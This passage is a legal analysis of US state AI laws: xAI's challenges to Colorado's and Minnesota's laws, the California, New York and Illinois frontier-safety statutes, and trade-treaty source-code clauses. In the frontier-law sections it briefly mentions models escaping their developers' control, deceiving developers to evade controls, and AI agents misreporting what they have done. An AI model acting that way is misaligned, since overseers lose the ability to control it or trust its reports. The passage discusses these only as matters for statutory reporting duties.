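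The Act's definition of discrimination also exempted the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

### The claims against it

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Act would force the company to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on race, and to publish statements about bias that it would rather not make. It adds that Colorado could instead test AI models itself and publish the results. That is a serious argument under strict scrutiny, but a state's own tests would not show what a developer had done to its training data.

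The Act covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, which weakens the claim that Colorado was imposing an ideology. If "unlawful" refers to existing anti-discrimination law, developers had to help prevent discrimination that was already illegal. xAI argued elsewhere in the complaint that existing statutes prohibit discriminatory outcomes in the same areas.

The commerce claim challenged the Act's reach beyond Colorado, since the Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a health company with no Colorado office that uses Grok in a decision about a Coloradan visiting one of its clinics in another state. xAI also cited a 2022 case in which an appeals court objected to a Minnesota law that covered bullion sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world. xAI does have ties to Colorado, as it told the court that it has customers there, but the state could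 have avoided the argument by limiting the Act to opportunities offered in Colorado.

xAI argued that the Act was vague, asking how far back "historical discrimination" goes and what counts as a "substantial factor", which the Act defined to include "any use" of AI to generate content that became a basis for a decision. Its complaint about "reasonable care" is weaker because courts routinely apply that standard in negligence cases. xAI also pointed out that the Act contained no legislative findings. Colorado could easily have included them, and findings on biased hiring or lending software would have helped the state answer several of the claims.

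The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) relies only on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how far a state may treat people differently because of race or sex. xAI had made its own equal-protection claim. The department put forward two theories:

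- The Act compelled discrimination. A developer responsible for unintended differences between groups would have to adjust its model's output by race or sex to remove them.
- The Act authorised discrimination, because the diversity exemption let companies favour some groups on purpose.

A court that accepted the first theory would also cast doubt on federal employment law, which likewise restricts practices that have an unjustified disparate impact. The exemption was an easier target, especially after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Even so, a company can widen its pool of applicants by advertising a job in more places, without preferring any applicant when it hires. It would also be hard to show that a general-purpose model such as Grok meets the "sole purpose" condition.

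### The replacement

On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado to pause enforcement, according to HR Dive (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI would have 28 days after the state issued final rules or replaced the law to file a new injunction motion or an amended complaint.

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued.

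The text of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), changes most of the duties:

| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Developer's disclosures | To deployers, the public and the attorney general | To deployers, with protection for trade secrets |
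| Deployer's internal work | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| People affected | Notice, the main reasons for an adverse decision, and a chance to correct data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Notice, a description of the AI's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and a chance to correct data and ask for human review where commercially reasonable |
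| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |

The new law keeps broadly similar rights for someone turned down for a job or a loan, but it requires much less of developers. It also exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. xAI's consumer terms already forbid "high-stakes automated decisions", so the consumer version of Grok probably falls outside the new law. xAI's terms for business products contain no such express ban.

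### How much the lawsuit changed

Most of the new law's main features predate the suit. Polis signed the 2024 Act with "reservations" and urged legislators to re-examine it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and other leading Colorado Democrats asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027, when the new law takes effect. A bill that August would have replaced most of the Act with lighter transparency rules, but legislators agreed only to postpone the Act from February to June 2026.

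Polis then convened a working group, which published a draft on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued. The draft dropped the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. According to Bloomberg Government, it would make developers liable for discrimination if a deployer used their system as designed, and deployers liable if they used it in some other way. SB 26-189 divides responsibility in much the same way.

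*Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff, mentions several task forces that preceded the new law but does not mention the suit. One of the law's sponsors said it reflected "years of work", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Sponsors have an obvious reason not to credit a lawsuit, but the earlier drafts support this sponsor's claim.

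The suit may still have affected whether the bill passed that spring. The same officials had wanted changes in 2025 and failed to get them, and when xAI sued, nobody had yet introduced the working group's draft. If legislators had failed again, Weiser would have had to defend an Act he had publicly called "really problematic" against both xAI and the federal government. But legislators had a deadline anyway, because the session ended in mid-May and the Act was due to take effect on 30 June. The suit probably made another postponement less attractive, but it had little visible influence on the new law's content.

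### Colorado's new rules

Weiser's office has to write detailed rules by 1 January 2027. It published a draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft sets standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least a year after the final rules to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that offer does not bind it later. Crenshaw also objected that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and that parts of the draft go beyond the statute. Tobacco companies made a similar argument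 about exceeding the statute against the FDA's 11 cigarette warnings, so that objection may return in a lawsuit. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

The new law gives Weiser's department only $46,190 for this in the first year, based on an estimate that it needs two-fifths of one extra employee.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that xAI's suit was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Read literally, SB 26-189 does not repeal the old Act until 1 January 2027, six months after the old duties were due to begin, so the pause in enforcement may have benefited xAI. From January, most of xAI's claims, and the Justice Department's objection to the diversity exemption, will concern provisions that no longer exist. xAI would have to amend its complaint to challenge the new law.

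### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make "nudified" images. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes these as realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part the original photo did not. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

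The ban became law on 7 May, after 197 legislators voted for it and one voted against. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after an image-editing feature launched on X, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

#### The argument that it is too broad

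xAI argues that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts images by their content and covers many harmless ones. The company says that the ban could apply to pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, as TechSpot reports, and that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image, but even a small chance of it could lead a company to block more than the law requires. xAI told the court that it would suspend some features for Minnesota users, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

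The best argument against the ban is that it could lead companies to block lawful images, and even people who dislike nudification apps can accept it. A company can't easily tell in advance which of millions of requests will produce an illegal image. When a single mistake may cost half a million dollars, the cheapest response is to turn off all editing of images of people, which would also stop lawful satire or fashion pictures.

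The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered that xAI had in effect conceded that the ban has many constitutional uses. Because this is a facial challenge, a few odd examples will not be enough to strike down the law, particularly if a court reads "intimate part" narrowly. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* also notes that xAI's own policies already forbid some of what Minnesota bans, so the ban restricts less additional speech than its wording suggests.

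#### Why the judge refused to suspend it

Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to suspend the ban, without choosing between these arguments. His main reason was that xAI had sued 81 days after the ban became law and only five days before it took effect. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 31 July, that he had asked the two sides to agree on a temporary standstill but they had not.

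The judge refused the preliminary injunction in September, writing that a company that "genuinely feared" irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He added that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in reducing nudified images. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later.

Frank had recent support from the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the court refused to suspend Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction.

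But 81 days is much shorter than 16 months. xAI sued California about 15 months after that state's law was signed and Colorado after almost 23 months, so Minnesota was the quickest of its three suits. A company also needs time to study a new law and prepare its case. Frank's reasoning is more convincing about the final few days, because xAI could have given him several weeks to consider the motion before the ban took effect.

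#### The appeal

The Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement on 2 October while it considers xAI's appeal. Bot Mutiny reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may have thought that xAI was likely to win on free speech, or that Frank had given too much weight to the delay. The order is not a ruling that the ban is unconstitutional. As of early December, the court did not appear to have decided the appeal.

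Under *CASA*, Minnesota can probably still enforce the ban against other nudification services, because xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against itself. News reports nonetheless describe the whole ban as blocked. The state's motion to dismiss the suit, which argues partly that xAI lacks standing, is on hold.

### Settling and fighting

Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, said he was "extremely proud" to defend the ban. Colorado's attorney general, Weiser, had spent almost two years asking legislators to change his state's Act. xAI quoted his criticism in its complaint, and could argue that even the official responsible for enforcing the Act thought it was badly made. The company had no similar criticism from Minnesota to quote. Frank mentioned the nearly unanimous vote for the ban when he weighed the public interest. Such political support can help a state at the injunction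 stage, but it has little bearing on whether a law violates the First Amendment, which exists partly to protect unpopular speech from large majorities.

xAI won a pause in both states, after 18 days in Colorado and 67 in Minnesota. By refusing a standstill, Minnesota gained about two months in which its ban applied to Grok. Colorado gave up enforcement before its Act had even taken effect, but it then removed the provisions that were hardest to defend. Settling made sense for a state that already wanted a different law. For a state that is content with its law, a standstill would give the company the delay it wants before any judge has examined its case.

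Companies will probably respond to Frank's ruling by suing earlier. A state could prepare by allowing several months between signing a law and enforcing it, to give its lawyers time to gather evidence before the first hearing. Colorado shows the risk of allowing too much time. Its first Act was due to start more than 20 months after Polis signed it, and opponents used that period to win one postponement and then a replacement.

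## The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged any of them in court, so any account of their legal weak points is a prediction, based mostly on cases about other products.

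### What the laws require

All three laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Running that many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

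A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The law doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough.

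Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the state. California and Illinois, but not New York, also forbid them from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers.

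"Catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

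The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of this wording. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
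| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Statement that large developers must file to operate in the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

### Why nobody has sued yet

Axios pointed out that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 named only one state AI law, Colorado's. The federal government has since intervened in a case seeking to invalidate that law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to be its first attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down. xAI has sued three states, but over laws other than the frontier safety laws. Frontier developers are defendants in a lawsuit about catastrophic risk. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*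 (2026) reports that online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies in November to halt further development.

The main reason is probably that complying costs developers little. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a court order suspending the law would save them little. A lawsuit would also draw attention to a company's wish to keep its safety practices private. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and the Illinois audit, probably the most expensive duty, does not begin until 2028. A company that wants to stop the audit has plenty of time to sue, although the Minnesota ruling on xAI's late filing is a reason not to wait until the last few weeks.

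### Frameworks and published risk assessments

A developer could argue that these laws force it to publish opinions about a contested danger. The Ninth Circuit accepted similar arguments against California's climate-risk reporting requirement and its children's online safety law (see the discussion of California's training-data law).

The argument is fairly weak against the frameworks. A framework describes policies the company chose itself, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require social media companies to publish their existing moderation policies. SB 53 goes a little further, because a company with no framework has to write one covering ten topics the state chose. But the company can write that it sees little risk and explain why.

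The published risk assessments are harder to defend, because a developer has to tell the public what it concluded about whether its own product could contribute to mass deaths. Sokhansanj and Arnold think courts may, without saying so, be more sceptical of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. The states can reply that a company need only summarise assessments it carried out under its own framework. An assessment combines facts about the model, such as its completing 12 of 20 hacking tasks in a test, with a judgment about whether they amount to a catastrophic risk.

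The states would also have trouble showing that the assessments are commercial speech, which courts protect less. Judge Bernal accepted California's training-data summaries as commercial because they help people compare AI models. Assessments of catastrophic risk fit this doctrine poorly because it concerns information for customers, and most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model. The states could argue that businesses and investors want to know whether a developer might cause a disaster, and evidence of that interest would strengthen the argument.

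The same wording may be more likely to survive a court challenge in New York than in Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to calorie counts. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, ruled in 2006 against a state law that made shops put a large "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. It applied strict scrutiny because it considered the label much more a matter of opinion than a statement of a product's ingredients. The text of the Illinois act also gives a court less evidence of why the law is needed. California and New York both included findings about the risks and the gaps in voluntary reporting, while the Illinois act goes straight from its title to its definitions.

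#### A ban on misleading statements

All three laws also forbid frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. This duty has attracted less attention than the frameworks, but it may be easier to challenge in court. It could apply to a chief executive's newspaper article or testimony to Congress, because it isn't limited to advertising or to the documents the laws require. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals, partly because the ban covered lies in almost any setting.

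The laws excuse a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a company could owe a penalty for a sincere view that a court finds unreasonable. This is a real problem because experts disagree so much about AI catastrophe. A legislature could avoid most of it by limiting the ban to required documents and statements to customers and investors.

### Reports that only the state sees

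Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state and are exempt from public records laws, so requiring them is much easier to defend against a compelled-speech claim than requiring public documents. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected such a claim from an investment manager that had to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the commission was the only audience.

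The best precedent for a challenger is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to disclose their major donors confidentially to its attorney general. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it could frighten donors away and the state hardly used the information to start investigations. California had also published nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms by mistake. AI incident reports don't identify a cause's supporters, so most of the Court's reasoning doesn't apply to them. But a state that leaked the reports or never read them would still give a challenger useful evidence.

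Regular data demands can also violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In 2019 a federal judge in New York suspended a city ordinance that required Airbnb and a rival to hand over data every month on their hosts and bookings. The AI laws require far less. A developer submits a summary of its own assessments, normally every three months, and California lets it choose another reasonable schedule.

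These duties are legally safe partly because they cover so little. For example, the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition until someone was killed or injured.

New York's law is open to one further legal challenge. It lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. If the office relied on that provision to create a major new duty, a developer could argue, as the challengers of New York City's soda limit successfully did, that it was making policy that belongs to the legislature.

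### Outside audits

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out Illinois's annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary to check compliance, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

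None of the three laws lets state officials enter a developer's offices, but a developer could still argue that the audit is a government search carried out by a private firm. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), where private railways had to test staff for drugs after accidents. It upheld the tests as reasonable, however. The developer could also cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which held that the city couldn't punish hotels for refusing to show police their guest registers unless the hotels first had a chance to have a neutral person review the demand.

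Illinois has good answers to objections to its audit requirement. The developer chooses its auditor, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty for failing to have an audit, and must do so in court, so a judge would hear the developer's objections before it had to pay anything.

The duty to publish the results is more vulnerable. A developer must put the auditor's report on its website within 30 days, with redactions. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped California from making a utility put a critic's newsletter in its billing envelopes. Illinois can reply that listed companies have long published their auditors' opinions. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, while SB 315 refers to "generally accepted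 auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI safety. Illinois could avoid most of the speech claim by publishing the reports itself.

An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but California dropped the requirement before passing the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has given auditors two years less to agree on what a good audit looks like.

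### Redactions and trade secrets

SB 53 lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The New York and Illinois laws do the same. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

Letting developers redact secrets removes most of the basis for the claim that cigarette companies won against a Massachusetts law and that xAI is making against California's training-data law. Neither of those laws let companies withhold a secret. A developer could argue that even describing a redaction gives rivals a hint, but the frontier laws don't require any description that would. The developer could still bring an as-applied claim if a state later disputed a particular redaction.

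Redactions leave the public less informed. A developer decides for itself what to remove, and in California nobody outside the company routinely checks those decisions. New York's original act was stronger because it would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois relies on auditors, who see the full documents and could report an unnecessary redaction, but the state itself receives only the redacted audit report.

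### Where the wording is unclear

A vagueness claim would probably begin with the definition of "catastrophic risk", which gives a number for the size of the harm but none for its likelihood. A developer can't tell from the words "foreseeable and material" whether the definition covers a one in ten, one in a thousand or one in a million chance that its model helps someone cause 50 deaths.

Courts tolerate a good deal of vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance on selling drug paraphernalia, reasoning that businesses can plan carefully and ask officials what a rule means. Frontier developers have large legal departments, the penalties are civil, and each developer writes most of its own framework, so a facial challenge should fail. A court would be stricter if it thought the unclear words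 discouraged speech, which is another reason to worry about the ban on misleading statements.

The least clear duty concerns deception by a model. A developer must report when a model, outside a test, deceives it to escape its controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". AI agents sometimes misreport what they have done, and engineers may reasonably disagree about which cases count. In New York and Illinois, the developer has 72 hours to report once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that this has happened. Reporting doubtful cases carries little risk for developers because the reports are confidential. New York's office can clarify the duty in regulations, but SB 53 gives California's emergency office express power to make rules only about which federal requirements it will accept as equivalent.

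Illinois's law also leaves unclear who is responsible for a model that another company modifies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would have specified that the original developer isn't responsible as a frontier developer for an unaffiliated company's modified version, but the enacted definition omits that sentence. California's definition is clearer because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a small company that lightly adapts another company's frontier model should fall outside it.

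### Effects in other states

None of these laws discriminates against out-of-state developers, so a challenger under the dormant Commerce Clause would have to rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids even-handed laws whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with their local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have required it to build a packing plant for about $200,000 although it already had one nearby in California.

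In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt expects the Justice Department to use *Pike* against state AI laws, because nobody can train or offer a model in just one state. The obvious obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the pork industry made a similar argument about farms. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states.

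They were much more divided on *Pike*. Five of them thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted for California because she thought judges couldn't weigh money against the moral value of treating pigs better. An AI developer could argue that safety benefits are easier to compare with costs, since economists routinely put a price on a reduced risk of death. That might answer Barrett's objection, but the comparison would probably favour the states, because publishing a few documents costs little and even a slightly lower probability of a disaster that kills more than 50 people is worth a lot.

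The burden on developers is also lighter because the states' laws are similar. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that all three states use the same core template. Both descriptions are fair, since a developer can mostly write one framework and follow the shortest reporting deadline in all three states, but only Illinois makes it pay for an audit. All three laws also let states accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules.

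New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and Illinois's law has one only for its filing requirement. Read literally, SB 53 covers a developer that trains a model in Texas and never offers it to Californians. A court would probably infer a geographic limit, but the legislature could have written one into the law with a single sentence.

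### Code and model output as speech

Manatt also expects the Justice Department to argue that a model's output is speech and that state-mandated safeguards therefore restrict the content of that speech. Litigants have long made this argument in software cases.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, but federal export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the decision isn't binding.

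The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. But it added that code also has functions, which the government may regulate under a more lenient test. The Second Circuit applied this distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

AI companies have a newer precedent in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A developer can argue that it does something similar when it trains a model to prefer some answers over others. But the Court left open how it would treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a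 platform that lets an AI decide what to remove is expressing anything. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

If courts come to treat model output as speech, that would greatly affect a law telling developers which questions a model may answer. It would have less effect on a rule requiring them to lock up model weights or test whether a model can break into computer networks. Newspapers publish protected speech, but their printing plants still have to follow the fire code. Model weights also have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's source code, because nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers. A ban on publishing weights would be closer to his case, since researchers share them to study and build on each other's work.

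This argument largely doesn't apply to SB 53, because the law doesn't require a model to give or refuse any particular answer. It raises the older speech problem of making the company itself publish something.

### What SB 1047 would have done

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train.

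| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Claim that the change avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer follows its own framework | Vagueness; prior restraint on publishing a model |
| Before training | Security measures and a way to shut the model down | No specific measures | Control of work done in other states |
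| State's access | Unredacted safety protocol | No express right to unredacted documents | Disclosure of trade secrets |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | Search claims; unclear audit standards |
| Data centres | Operators identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | None | Search claims over customer records |
| Top penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat, if the violation caused or threatened serious harm | $1 million | Excessive fines |

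Several of the claims in the last column were weak. For instance, courts apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases every day, so the term is hard to attack as vague. SB 53 also relies more on publication than SB 1047 did, and lost some legal protection as a result. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit counted it against California that the state could have regulated emissions directly. SB 1047 would have regulated directly in this sense, by requiring developers to test their models, secure them and be able to switch them off. The narrower SB 53 therefore avoided several claims about vagueness, trade secrets and commerce, but left California more dependent on winning a First Amendment case.

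SB 53 provides much less protection than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model it believes is very dangerous, as long as its framework allows the release and it publishes an honest summary. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a judge to block the release. The maximum fine is also smaller. Under SB 53 it is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of about $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train.

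AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reasonably argues for starting small, with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that it regulated models based only on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security. His veto had little to do with constitutional law. New York also scaled back its bill. The earlier text, described in Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. Since nobody had sued over either text, it would be hard to show that fear of litigation, and not ordinary lobbying, weakened them.

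### Stronger powers

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of their ownership and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs. This works more like registration than licensing, because neither law expressly lets officials reject a developer on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. They include mandatory outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

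A developer whose training run the government had blocked would probably claim a prior restraint. It would argue that training creates information, and that the court in *Bernstein* rejected a licensing requirement for publishing code. The government could answer that training builds a product. A drug's formula is information too, but companies can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. That answer is strongest if the government blocks training over measurable dangers, such as the ability to hack power grids or design pathogens. It would be much weaker if the danger were that a model might spread misinformation or persuade people too well, because then the government would be objecting to the effect of words.

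A legislature could prepare for a court ruling that training is speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censors to hold up a film only briefly, and only if they went to court promptly and proved their case. A training law could similarly give the regulator a few weeks to go to court and prove its case.

The money at stake would make lawsuits more likely. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 60 to 90 days would cost about $290 million to $430 million. A developer could recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers. It might still claim compensation for a regulatory taking, but the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra* decision (2002) held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a 90-day pause should be safer from such a claim. The developer would be entitled to a fair hearing before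 the order or soon after it.

Placing resident evaluators at AI companies would invite the search claims that the present laws mostly avoid. The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms, if the statute limits their time, place and scope. In *Patel* it refused to add hotels to that list, and AI companies have been regulated for a much shorter time than hotels. Developers might also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which held that California could not give union organisers access to farms without compensating the owners. That opinion made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit, so a licensing system could make the use of resident evaluators easier to defend.

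Congress would be better placed than a state to create these powers. A California order blocking a training run in Texas would invite a serious claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, and the burden on interstate commerce that courts weigh under the *Pike* test would be far heavier than that of publishing a few documents. A federal statute would avoid that claim, but after the Supreme Court's recent decisions on agency authority, it would have to explicitly grant the power to issue such orders.

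## AI rules under trade agreements and European law

Most frontier developers are American, so a foreign government that regulates them may face claims under a trade agreement or pressure from the White House. By early December 2026, no trade or investment tribunal appeared to have ruled on an AI safety rule, so the treaty arguments are untested. The US government has already threatened tariffs over other digital rules. In the European Union, companies can go to court themselves, and Meta and TikTok have won a case there over the fees that online platforms pay for their own supervision.

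### Clauses on source code

Source code is the set of instructions programmers write for a piece of software. Companies usually keep it secret, and some governments have demanded it from foreign firms as a condition of entering their markets. Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020, bans such demands. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which the United States has not joined, contains an older version of the ban in Article 14.17. Both clauses protect only software that belongs to someone from another member country, so neither stops California from demanding code from an American developer.

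The text of the USMCA clause, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), differs from the CPTPP's in several ways:

| | USMCA Article 19.16 | CPTPP Article 14.17 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Source code |
| Which software | Any software | Mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure |
| Access for regulators and courts | Allowed for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against leaks | No general exception, only one for patent matters |
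| Orders to change the code | Not mentioned | Allowed where necessary to comply with a lawful rule |

Public Citizen, a consumer group, complains that the USMCA has far fewer exceptions than the original trans-Pacific text. That is fair for the rules on where companies keep their servers, but only partly fair for those on source code. The USMCA protects the source code of more software, but it also gives regulators an express right of access that the CPTPP lacks.

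It is unclear how far either clause protects an AI model. Developers write source code to train and run a model, but its abilities depend mostly on its weights, which nobody wrote. The USMCA protects an algorithm only if it is expressed in source code, so a regulator could argue that the clause does not cover weights. A developer would reply that weights serve the same function as code in ordinary software and are at least as valuable to a thief. The regulator probably has the better argument on the wording.

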